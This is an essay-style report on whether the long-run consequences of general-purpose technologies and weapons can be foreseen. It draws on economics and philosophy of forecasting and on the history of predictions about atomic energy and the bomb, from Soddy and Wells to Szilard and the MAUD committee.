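# How far the long-run consequences of general-purpose technologies and weapons can be foreseen

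## The technologies in question and what it means to foresee their effects

A few technologies, including printing, the steam engine and electricity, kept reshaping the societies that adopted them for generations. Nuclear fission may be another, though people have lived with it for a much shorter time. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about how much of this change anyone could have foreseen. Their disagreement matters in practice because governments, firms and scientists have to decide whether to fund, publish or restrict a technology before its effects are visible. They disagree partly because they use "technology" and "foresee" to mean very different things.

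### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes in the fields that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the idea into the theory of economic growth in a 1995 paper. Jovanovic and Rousseau restated these three characteristics in their comparison of electricity with information technology.

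Electricity has all three. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey suggest judging its spread by what stops working when a whole city loses power. It took a long time to improve. Experimenters had worked on electricity and magnetism for about two hundred years before the telegraph, and generators developed from the magneto to the dynamo before electricity became a general source of power.

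Electricity prompted other inventions in the factory. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one central shaft, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand near it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order they were used. Together with machine tools that could cut pre-hardened steel, this new layout prepared the way for Henry Ford's assembly line.

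The category has no sharp boundary. Bekar and colleagues use six characteristics instead of three, adding, for instance, that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, and they concede that such technologies differ from others only in degree. They write that the electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but that people can argue about when it changed. Some economists accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, while Bekar and the same colleagues listed twenty-four across all of history in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005). Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book, asked why it included ships and printing presses but not the screw, since almost every mechanical device needs screws.

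In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas concluded that even electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology, because they found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of industries than those citing chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues reply that patents for radio, television or the computer did not typically mention that these inventions could not exist without electricity. That seems right, since citations record legal and technical links to particular inventions and miss a dependence so complete that nobody states it.

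Identifying a technology as general-purpose is also of limited help in forecasting its effects. Lasers have the six characteristics, with uses from astronomy to shop checkouts, but they caused no great upheaval. Bekar and colleagues attribute this to how easily lasers fitted into the existing economy. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It finds that productivity gains varied widely between countries, with no general boost. A forecaster who had correctly identified electricity as a general-purpose technology would therefore still have had to predict how each country would use it.

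### Weapons of mass destruction and dual use

Economists recognise a general-purpose technology by what it becomes over decades, whereas diplomats defined weapons of mass destruction by what they do when used. The United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined them in 1948 to distinguish them from conventional weapons. Its definition, quoted in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), covers "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. Radioactive material weapons, now known as radiological weapons, harm people by scattering radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion.

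According to TIME's *Armaments*, another proposal before the Commission, from the American adviser Franklin Lindsay, was to count as a weapon of mass destruction any invention able to destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. Lindsay's test was based only on scale, whereas the 1948 wording names kinds of weapon and applies a test of scale only to weapons not yet invented. Under the 1948 wording, a single shell of nerve gas counts even if it would kill fewer people than a night of ordinary bombing.

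The clause about future weapons is itself a small piece of foresight, and it did not require the Commission to guess what those weapons would be. As the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) points out, the Commission allowed for the invention of new types.

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and military or harmful applications. Technologies move from military to civilian use and from civilian to military use. James Watt could not get accurate cylinders for his steam engines until he went to John Wilkinson, who bored cannon, as Ruttan (2006) recounts in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, a history of what American military spending did for civilian industry. In a lecture of the same year and title, Ruttan describes how Boeing paid for the development of its 707 airliner by winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel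 bombers in flight. Ruttan applies the term "dual use" to aeronautical research that served both military and commercial aircraft. This report uses the term more broadly, to include harm done by people outside any army.

A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and was used as a poison gas in the First World War, but it did not change how factories were organised.

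### Where nuclear technology belongs

Nuclear bombs, power reactors and many medical isotopes depend on the same physics. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The outcome depends on *k*, the average number of those neutrons that cause another fission.

In a reactor running at steady power, the operators hold *k* at 1, so each fission leads to one more and the reactor produces heat at a constant rate. In a bomb, the designers push *k* well above 1. If *k* were 2, the number of fissions would double at every step, and after about eighty steps, or about a millionth of a second, the chain would have split roughly as many nuclei as there are in a kilogram of uranium-235. Making medical isotopes requires only the reactor's neutrons. Technicians place a target inside the reactor, where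 it absorbs neutrons or splits, and then extract the radioactive products that hospitals use for scans and treatment.

Institutions as well as physics linked the civilian and military nuclear programmes. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine. Ruttan shows that this decision led directly to the first large civilian plant in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. By the mid-1960s two designs cooled by ordinary water had become the industry standard. The weapons programme supplied the enriched uranium.

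Ruttan calls nuclear power the clearest case in his book of a general-purpose technology that nobody would have developed without military demand. He also reports a conjecture by Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the nuclear industry, that without the threat of war, reactor research would have gone ahead slowly and small reactors would have made isotopes, mainly for medicine and industry.

Nuclear technology is dual-use, and one of its forms is a weapon of mass destruction. Economists disagree about whether it is also general-purpose. Ruttan includes it among six general-purpose technologies, alongside aircraft, computers and the Internet. *Economic Transformations* lists twenty-four, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, but omits nuclear energy. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also omits it from its historical examples, though those are only examples.

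Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Ruttan asks only for a pervasive impact across a number of industries, while Bekar and colleagues also require that no other technology could do the job. A power reactor boils water to turn a turbine, and coal and gas can do the same. Ruttan's chapter treats nuclear energy together with electric power, and describes the hope, which he says came to nothing, that cheap nuclear power would renew electricity as a source of growth. Read this way, electricity is the general-purpose technology and the reactor is one of several ways to supply it. Bekar and colleagues make the same distinction for the steam turbine, which they regard as a complement to electricity, not a part of it.

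Leaving nuclear energy off the list therefore looks better supported than putting it on. The economist Jurgen Brauer, in *Review article*, also found the research in Ruttan's book too casual for its conclusions, though he was criticizing the book as a whole. That judgment about nuclear energy could change. Bekar and colleagues describe hydrogen fuel cells as having many of the right characteristics but not yet being efficient enough to spread through the economy, and a defender of nuclear power could say the same of reactors. For now, though, a comparison between nuclear weapons and electricity compares two different kinds of technology.

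### Five questions inside one

"Could anyone have foreseen the consequences?" combines at least five questions, and a forecaster may answer one well and another badly. The motor car shows how much these questions differ.

1. Can anyone build the device? Karl Benz patented a petrol-driven car in 1886. Gas engines had been on sale for years by then, and an engineer who knew them had good reason to expect a vehicle sooner or later.

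2. What does it do physically? From the weight, the engine and the fuel, an engineer can calculate speed, range and stopping distance, and a chemist can work out how much carbon dioxide comes from each litre of petrol. Surprises remain even here. Chemists worked out only around 1950 how sunlight turns exhaust gases into smog.

3. Who will get it, and how soon? Early cars were playthings of the rich. Ford's assembly line then cut the price until ordinary American families could buy one, so the answer turned on a way of organising factories that did not exist when Benz filed his patent. (Whether anyone could later take the technology back is a further matter.)

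4. How will societies respond? The mass-produced family car helped to create the suburb, first in North America and then elsewhere, as Bekar and colleagues note. Governments built motorways and wrote traffic laws, and shops moved to where the parking was. None of this follows from the properties of an engine. It came from millions of households, firms and officials adjusting to one another.

5. Is the total effect good or bad? Cars gave people a freedom of movement that few would give up. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and exhaust gases warm the climate. Adding this up takes a judgement about what matters, as well as a comparison with a world without cars, which nobody can observe.

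The knowledge needed changes down the list, from engineering and physics to economics, then to politics and habit, and finally to ethics. Many disagreements about foresight arise because people are answering different questions. Someone who says physicists knew what a chain reaction would release can be right, and so can someone who says nobody knew how governments would behave once they had the bomb.

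"Foreseeable" also needs a standard, or any lucky guess would count. Here an effect is foreseeable if a forecast made with what people knew at the time could beat a simple baseline such as "no change". In 1910, for example, a forecast that the number of cars on American roads would keep growing for a few years as it had recently would have beaten that baseline. The standard works for whether a device can be built, what it does and who gets it, because events settle those questions. It works less well for social responses, where a forecast can be tested only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. There is no agreed outcome against which to score forecasts of the total effect.

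### Unforeseen, unforeseeable and unintended

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) is the classic treatment of why actions have results that the people acting did not expect. His reasons include ignorance, error and what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. He added that finding things out takes time and effort, so it can be sensible to act on incomplete knowledge. He also warned against assuming that an unanticipated effect must be a bad one.

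His reasons point to a distinction between unforeseen and unforeseeable effects, which matters for judging past forecasts. An effect is unforeseen if the people concerned did not expect it, but unforeseeable only if nobody could have made a useful forecast of it with the knowledge then available. In 1950, for example, Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, reportedly said that the one large calculator on show at the company's headquarters could handle all the important scientific calculations in the world. Yet two engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, had already started a company to build computers, and Ruttan records their disappointment when the firm that bought it showed little interest in the commercial market. Even if Watson did not foresee that market, others with much the same information did.

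An effect that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable, because the people best placed to look for it may have had no reason to. Conversely, one correct prediction picked out afterwards from a hundred wrong ones does not show that an effect was foreseeable, because nobody at the time could have known which prediction to believe.

Whether an effect is foreseen is separate from whether it is intended. No car maker intends road deaths, but every car maker, insurer and transport ministry expects them and can estimate next year's number fairly closely. Smog was also unintended, but no one who bought a car in 1910 expected it, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted it in detail with the chemistry of the day. Decision-makers can weigh a foreseen harm directly, but they can account for unforeseeable ones only through a general allowance for surprises, if at all.

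### The short record of the nuclear age

The first nuclear explosion took place in July 1945, and the only use of nuclear weapons in war followed within a month. The eighty-one years since then are enough to check many forecasts about who would build the bomb and what governments would do with it, but far too few to show what nuclear weapons do to societies over centuries. Evidence on that scale has to come from older technologies. Bekar and colleagues, for example, trace European colonial rule in the Americas, Asia and Africa to the three-masted sailing ship of the fifteenth century, and say that its social and political effects persist today.

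Borrowing evidence in this way carries two risks. The first is that a pattern found in one technology may not hold for another. Ships and printing presses changed the world through constant use, while nuclear weapons have had most of their influence without being detonated. The second is that the older cases make lasting effects look more common than they are, because historians study technologies that turned out to matter, such as the plough and the press, and seldom write books about the many inventions that faded within a generation.

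## Arguments that long-run effects cannot be foreseen

If the distant effects of technology cannot be foreseen even in principle, a much longer record of the nuclear age would not help much. Philosophers and economists have given four main reasons to think these effects cannot be foreseen: the growth of knowledge, the dependence of inventions on one another, the large effects that small causes can have, and the way technologies change the people who use them.

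### The growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the most ambitious argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the belief that scientific laws allow people to predict the course of history. He had Marxists in mind, who held that economic laws would bring capitalism down. In outline, his argument is:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
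2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny for anyone who thinks technology matters. Popper defends the second on logical grounds. Predicting a discovery in full requires saying what it is, and a forecaster who can do that has already made the discovery. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel.

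Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay from an institute that promotes the Austrian School of economics, objects that this is true only by definition. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later but do not have now. The definition does not show that there will be any such knowledge. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to.

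The objection is correct but weakens Popper's argument only somewhat. People have kept making discoveries that nobody expected, and the essay concedes that this will probably continue. Popper's second premise then rests partly on experience, which is still good support.

A more serious problem is the step from the premises to the conclusion, because knowledge can influence history without influencing every part of it. A demographer in 2026 can say roughly how many seventy-year-olds Japan will have in 2046, since nearly all of them already live there. A forecaster can also predict the results of discoveries without knowing their content. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. Engineers kept fairly close to that pace, using methods that Moore could not have described in 1965.

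Popper accepted much of this. He allowed predictions that certain developments would follow under certain conditions, and limited his refutation to developments that new knowledge could affect. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), a philosophical survey of what people can say about the distant future, adds that predictability is a matter of degree. The future is partly predictable to anyone who can rule out one scenario or give a reason to think one more probable than another.

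The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. Critics of Popper's reasoning cite him as someone who foresaw a discovery. Its defenders reply that Szilard already knew the relevant physics, that the rest was largely engineering, and that nobody could have made the same forecast in 1839.

Both sides are partly right. In 1933 a chain reaction still required a scientific discovery as well as engineering, because nobody knew of an element that would do what Szilard needed. He forecast instead that if some element releases two neutrons when it absorbs one, a large enough mass of it will sustain a chain reaction. This forecast is consistent with Popper's argument because Szilard did not name the element, which only a later discovery could identify. But a conditional forecast requires enough science to state the condition, and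 nobody had that in 1839, when atomic nuclei were unknown.

Popper's argument therefore applies fully to forecasts about technologies that rest on undiscovered science. Nobody can predict in any detail whether people will build these technologies or what they will do. Once scientists understand the underlying principles, his argument no longer rules out predicting whether a device is possible and what its physical effects will be. It still limits forecasts of who will get the device, how societies will respond and whether the total effect will be good, but only to the extent that these depend on later discoveries. For example, a forecaster in 1910 could not have allowed for the catalytic converter, which greatly reduced the exhaust gases that cause smog.

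### Uses that depend on other inventions

Popper was concerned with discoveries that nobody has made, but the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that people foresee badly even when an invention already works. One reason is that new technologies arrive in a primitive state, and nobody knows how far engineers will improve them. Another is that their effects depend on complementary inventions, which may not exist yet. Inventors also usually set out to solve one narrow problem, while the most important uses may solve problems that nobody has identified. An engineer could therefore understand a device completely and still not know its economic impact, which Rosenberg wrote cannot be "extrapolated out of a piece of hardware".

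The laser is one of Rosenberg's main examples. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, were at first unwilling to apply for a patent on it, because light waves had never been important to communications. Their reluctance was reasonable, since a laser is of little use to a telephone company without a glass fibre to carry the light, and the fibres of the early 1960s were not good enough. Once engineers had improved them, the combination transformed the industry. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. To foresee this, the lawyers would have had to predict progress in a second technology. Rosenberg notes that even in 1981, an excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss fibre optics at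 all.

People had radio before they knew they would use it for broadcasting. Guglielmo Marconi wanted to reach places that wires could not, such as ships at sea. He expected his customers to be navies, steamship companies and newspapers sending private messages over long distances. Broadcasting depends on strangers being able to listen in, which was a defect for private messages. When broadcasting was first proposed, a man who later became one of the industry's leaders could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon. Rosenberg finds that people in other periods also saw new technologies as supplements to old ones. In the 1830s and 1840s, for example, they thought of railways as feeders for the canals.

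Experts also misjudge how far a technology will improve. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences dismissed the gas turbine as an aircraft engine because it thought one would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg partly excuses Watson of IBM on related grounds, since the market for computers really was small as long as a computer filled a huge room and depended on 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes.

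Even people who foresaw the uses correctly could misjudge the timing by decades. Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that farsighted engineers around 1900 pictured how electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories, and electric lamps lit 3 percent of homes. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent. Rosenberg counts forty years between the dynamos of the early 1880s and a significant rise in measured factory productivity.

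The dynamo worked, but factory owners gained its full benefit only after redesigning their buildings, and few would scrap a steam-powered plant with years of use left in it. The early adopters were mostly new industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, that were setting up their first factories. Managers then spent decades learning by experiment how to organise production around electric power. Such delays also make a technology hard to control, because its effects may become visible only after people depend on it. This dilemma is named after David Collingridge.

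Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" may be a better word than "uncertainty" for the position of people judging the eventual uses of a laser or a computer, because they lack even a slightly informative probability distribution over the outcomes. His evidence does not quite support this, because he deliberately chose his anecdotes from the most important innovations of the century and collected failures of foresight without counting the successes. One of his own stories includes a success: Sarnoff, an immigrant without much education who later led the radio company RCA, imagined radio carrying news and music into every household. Sarnoff may have been one lucky guesser among many unlucky ones. The engineers in David's account are better evidence, because there were several of them and they were broadly right about where electricity would lead.

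David also made a forecast that Rosenberg's premises do not rule out. In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that productivity barely grew while firms everywhere were buying computers. From 1989 David argued, by analogy with the dynamo, that large gains could still come once firms had reorganised around the new machines. David (2000) reported some early support in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. American labour productivity had grown by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, but by around 2 percent a year since 1997 on a similar measure.

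For those years, at least, David's view did better than a forecast of "no change", although he could not have known which programs and websites people would invent. But his forecast was loose, since he expected the change to take decades and warned that nothing guaranteed it. American productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s. David also called the typical error of enthusiasts "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, because they see a bright distant future clearly but see the obstacles just ahead poorly.

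Rosenberg's argument is strongest against forecasts of who will adopt a technology, how soon, and what societies will do with it, and weaker against forecasts of physical effects. The gas turbine committee did get the engineering wrong, but the people who misjudged the laser and the radio knew what the devices did and could not foresee how people would use them. Rosenberg barely addresses whether the total effect is good or bad, beyond the point that nobody can add up effects they have not thought of.

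### Small causes and large effects

Long-run forecasts could fail even if nobody invented anything again. In some systems, small differences grow into large ones. Nobody can measure the present state of such a system exactly, so any forecast of it will eventually diverge from what happens. If human history is such a system, its distant course cannot be predicted.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the effect in 1961 while running a simple weather model on a computer. To repeat part of a run, he typed in a number from the printout, 0.506, where the machine had stored 0.506127. The two runs agreed at first, but the gap between them doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month all resemblance disappeared. This timing is consistent with the doubling rate, since the original gap was about one part in 4,000 and twelve doublings, which take forty-eight days, multiply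 a gap by 4,096.

More generally, if errors double every *d* days, a forecast that starts with an error of *e* and becomes useless at an error of *E* lasts about *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps surprisingly little. If Lorenz had typed in a number a thousand times more accurate, his forecast would have lasted only ten more doublings, or about forty days.

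Small causes can have large effects in human affairs too. A missed train can change which child a couple conceives, and that child may grow up to be a general or a chemist. In his reply to Rosenberg, Joel Mokyr gives the example of Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose energy and single-mindedness helped to establish one type of nuclear reactor. (Mokyr calls it a heavy-water reactor, but the US Navy's design used ordinary water.) With a different officer in charge, many of the world's nuclear power stations might now use another design. Mokyr concludes that most techniques people end up using were not inevitable.

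Yet totals are often predictable even when the details are not. Forecasters can say that next January in Boston will be colder than July, because the tilt of the Earth's axis gives the city less sunlight in January, even though they cannot yet say whether it will rain on a particular day. Averaging can also make totals predictable. Physicists can say when half the nuclei in a gram of radioactive material will have decayed, though not when any particular nucleus will. If *N* events are independent, the random scatter in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. In 100 tosses of a coin, the share of heads falls between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. In 10,000 tosses, it falls between 49 and 51 percent equally often.

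Averaging works much less well when events influence one another. For example, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, with every value equally likely. The first few draws largely determine where it settles. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that competing technologies can behave similarly when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. One design may then take the whole market, and an observer could foresee this without being able to predict which design it will be.

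Averaging over events doesn't help prediction much when there are only a few of them, or when one outweighs the rest. Next year's road deaths are fairly predictable because there are millions of drivers, whereas only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a single order from one of their leaders could matter more than everything the others do.

Some long-run outcomes may not depend on the path taken to them. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location is hard to predict one hour into her journey but easy to predict after five hours, when she will have arrived. He conjectures that, as long as research continues, people will likewise eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares this to pouring sand into a box, where the way someone pours determines where the piles rise first, but the whole box eventually fills. He gives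 no dates, and he allows that the conjecture may be false, for instance if some possible technology is too difficult to develop. He also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

Mokyr describes the history of technology as "bounded contingency" and compares it with evolution. Biologists cannot predict the next species, he writes, but they can say that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Mokyr does not consider narrowing the possibilities in this way to be prediction, while Bostrom counts ruling out even one scenario as a degree of predictability. They disagree mostly about what counts as prediction. If a forecast has to beat a simple baseline, ruling out a scenario is useful only when people would otherwise have taken it seriously, and Mokyr's insect example does not meet that condition.

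The argument from small causes therefore rules out distant forecasts of particular events, such as which country will adopt a technology first or which leader will start a war. It does not affect forecasts of what a device physically does. Adoption and social responses may be foreseeable decades ahead when they are the sum of millions of fairly separate decisions, but may not be when they depend on a few leaders or on users copying one another. The total effect is just as hard to judge whenever a single unforeseeable event could dominate it.

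### Human choices and changing values

Bostrom's conjecture concerns the capabilities that people will have. He is more doubtful about whether anyone can judge in advance what they will do with them. Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, names three difficulties for anyone trying to assess such a revolution ethically when it has barely begun. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, human agency has a problematic role in bringing it about, and it reshapes culture and perhaps human nature as well as material conditions. He presents these as difficulties and does not claim to prove that assessment is impossible. The argument they suggest has four steps:

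1. The effects of a technology depend on what people choose to do with it.
2. People's choices depend partly on their culture and values.
3. A technological revolution changes culture and values.
4. So people at its start cannot be sure how later generations will use the technology, or by what standards they will judge the results.

*Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), Bostrom's short precis of the same theme, uses printing as one example. Gutenberg's press was a major factor in the Reformation and the scientific revolution and helped to spread literacy. A few hundred years later, printers used an improved version of the same technology to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. Someone who fully understood movable type still could not have predicted from it which books people would write.

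Farming, another of the precis's examples, shows why the standards matter. When people in and around Mesopotamia took up agriculture about 11,000 years ago, the population exploded while nutrition and quality of life got worse, at least at first. A hunter-gatherer who cared about eating well might have called that a disaster, but people raised in a farming village had never known the older way of life and may have cared more about their land and harvest.

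People can also change an outcome by reacting to a forecast of it, as Merton argued in 1936. His example was Marx's prediction that wealth would become concentrated while the masses grew poorer. Merton thought the prediction had encouraged workers to organise, and that their unions then slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

One can reply that human choices follow patterns. People usually buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper, and governments tend to want the weapons their rivals have. These patterns support rough forecasts, even though individuals can be unpredictable. The first generation also has standards to judge by, even if values later change. A scientist deciding whether to publish a discovery has to act on the values she has now, and learning that her great-grandchildren will feel differently would not show her that they will be right. Some judgements also hardly depend on whose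 values one uses, since few people in any period have wanted their own city destroyed.

But later approval is weak evidence that a change was for the better. If printing helped form the values of modern readers, they might have approved of it almost however it had turned out. The precis recommends modesty about prediction and, in the meantime, attention to easily overlooked effects, including those on culture, the balance of power, people's preferences, population size and the further inventions a technology makes possible.

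Of the four arguments, Bostrom's applies most directly to whether the total effect is good or bad. It also limits forecasts of how societies will respond and, less directly, of who will want the technology. Physicists and engineers can still predict whether a device will work and what it will do. The argument also does not establish cluelessness, the philosophers' term for having no good reason to think the total long-run effects of one act better or worse than those of another. A physicist in 1945 could be sure that an atomic bomb would destroy a city, and that destroying a city would be terrible, without knowing whether the existence of such bombs would prevent more deaths than it caused.

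## What was and was not foreseen about nuclear technology

### The energy in the atom

By the early 1900s, scientists had good reason to think that atoms held enough energy to destroy a city, about forty years before anyone could release it. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had just worked out with Ernest Rutherford that radioactive atoms turn into other elements, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. The historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), collected what scientists wrote about atomic energy over the next few decades, including the guesses that turned out to be wrong.

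Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Since radium decays slowly enough to give out heat for thousands of years, its atoms had to store an enormous amount of energy. Rutherford argued in 1904 that other radioactive elements must store about as much, and perhaps ordinary elements too. By about 1915 Soddy estimated that a pound of matter held as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite. This was too low, since the fission of a pound of uranium releases dozens of times more, but it was far more than a pound of any explosive of the time could release.

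Nobody knew how to release the energy in atoms, and the more careful writers made their forecasts conditional. William Ramsay said in 1911 that the whole future of the human race would change if someone found a catalyst to speed up the decay of ordinary elements. Others considered whether the result would be good. In 1919 Oliver Lodge looked forward to a fuel without smoke or ash, though he expected an occasional explosion, while Charles Parsons feared what people would do with it. Some guesses were sillier. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles.

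H. G. Wells drew on Soddy for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and airmen later drop "atomic bombs" on the world's great cities. The date was a lucky guess. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) credits Wells with seeing how great an advantage such weapons would give to whoever attacked first. Wells was wrong about the physics. His bombs go on erupting for days, and one explosion looks like "the crater of a small volcano" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). He was also wrong about how societies would respond. In the novel, the survivors set up a world government that abolishes war.

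Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences in 1914 that Wells's idea did not look promising. At a scientific meeting in September 1933, he made the most famous wrong forecast in the subject, though how wrong it was depends on the wording. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, records his warning that hopes of getting power from changing atoms were "the merest moonshine". In a longer version, quoted by Badash and colleagues, he limited the claim to the means and knowledge then available, and that narrower claim was true. He was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, which used far more energy than the few successful collisions gave back (the physics blog Backreaction, 2011).

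Yet by *Nature*'s account, Rutherford also told the meeting that the neutron was certain to be a powerful tool for research. James Chadwick had discovered it in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Because the neutron has no electric charge, nuclei do not repel it, and it was the means of releasing nuclear energy that Rutherford lacked. He may have suspected this. Ord cites evidence, gathered by the historian John Jenkin, that Rutherford privately warned the British government that nuclear energy might one day decide a war. Still, anyone relying on his public statements, which he repeated until he died in 1937, would have been misled.

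### Szilard and the surprise of 1939

Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's lecture, and his irritation with it led him to think of the chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In a 2014 post on his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein found that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that its main examples relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks an official could reasonably have dismissed the patent in 1934. But when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, Szilard had already thought through what it might lead to.

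After that discovery, the chain reaction was easy to foresee. Ord reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said 10 percent. This is one of the few numerical probabilities anyone recorded. It can't be judged right or wrong from one outcome, because things with a 10 percent chance do sometimes happen.

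People were worse at judging the timing and the scale. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought the next generation would have to build any weapon. The first one exploded six and a half years later. Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could build one without turning the United States into a huge factory. When he later saw the plants of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, he joked that he had been right, but the project employed about 0.2 percent of the country's workforce at its peak.

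*Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 case study by Katja Grace, examines how much Szilard's foresight helped him. MIRI, the research institute that published the study, reports in its summary, *New report* (2015), that he was right that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one could have thousands of times the force of any earlier bomb, and that such weapons might matter in the conflict with Germany. His attempts to act on these predictions were less successful. His patent did not stop the idea from spreading or interest the military. He persuaded many physicists to withhold results, but Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several governments to start weapons programmes. The letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American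 programme. MIRI notes that nobody had separately checked these conclusions, but Ord's account is similar on most points.

Einstein and Szilard were right that an atomic bomb could be built, but they could not predict the consequences of their 1939 warning to Roosevelt. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

Soddy, Wells and Szilard are also a selected sample. People remember them because events proved them partly right, while scientists who were just as confident about radium lamps have been forgotten. Even these three mixed good forecasts with bad ones. In the passage about the storehouse, Soddy also imagined that the right detonator might return the whole earth to chaos. Ida Noddack correctly suggested in 1934 that uranium nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but she offered no proof and her colleagues took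 little notice. A minister who read Szilard's patent, Noddack's paper and Rutherford's lecture in 1934 would have had no good way of knowing which to believe.

### Forecasts from inside the bomb projects

Forecasts improved quickly once the physics was known. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government explaining that a bomb was practical and could destroy the centre of a big city. They expected the wind to spread radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians, which they thought might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. They also briefly stated the idea of nuclear deterrence, five years before anyone had a nuclear weapon, writing that no shelter would protect people on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

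A British committee code-named MAUD refined the estimates in July 1941, and Ord compares them with what happened. The committee expected an explosion equal to about 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13,000 tons, partly because it was larger than the committee had assumed. The cost estimates were much less accurate, because the physics used to predict the explosion was little help in predicting what it would take to build an industry that did not yet exist. The committee thought a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the same type of bomb cost more than forty times that. Each bomb cost about seventy times as much to produce as the committee had estimated.

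Even the bomb's explosive force remained uncertain until the first test in July 1945. Before the test, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, ran a betting pool on its yield. Their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, bet on 300 tons. The physicist Isidor Rabi won with 18,000 tons, reportedly because he arrived late and most of the lower numbers were taken. The modern estimate is a little over 20,000 tons.

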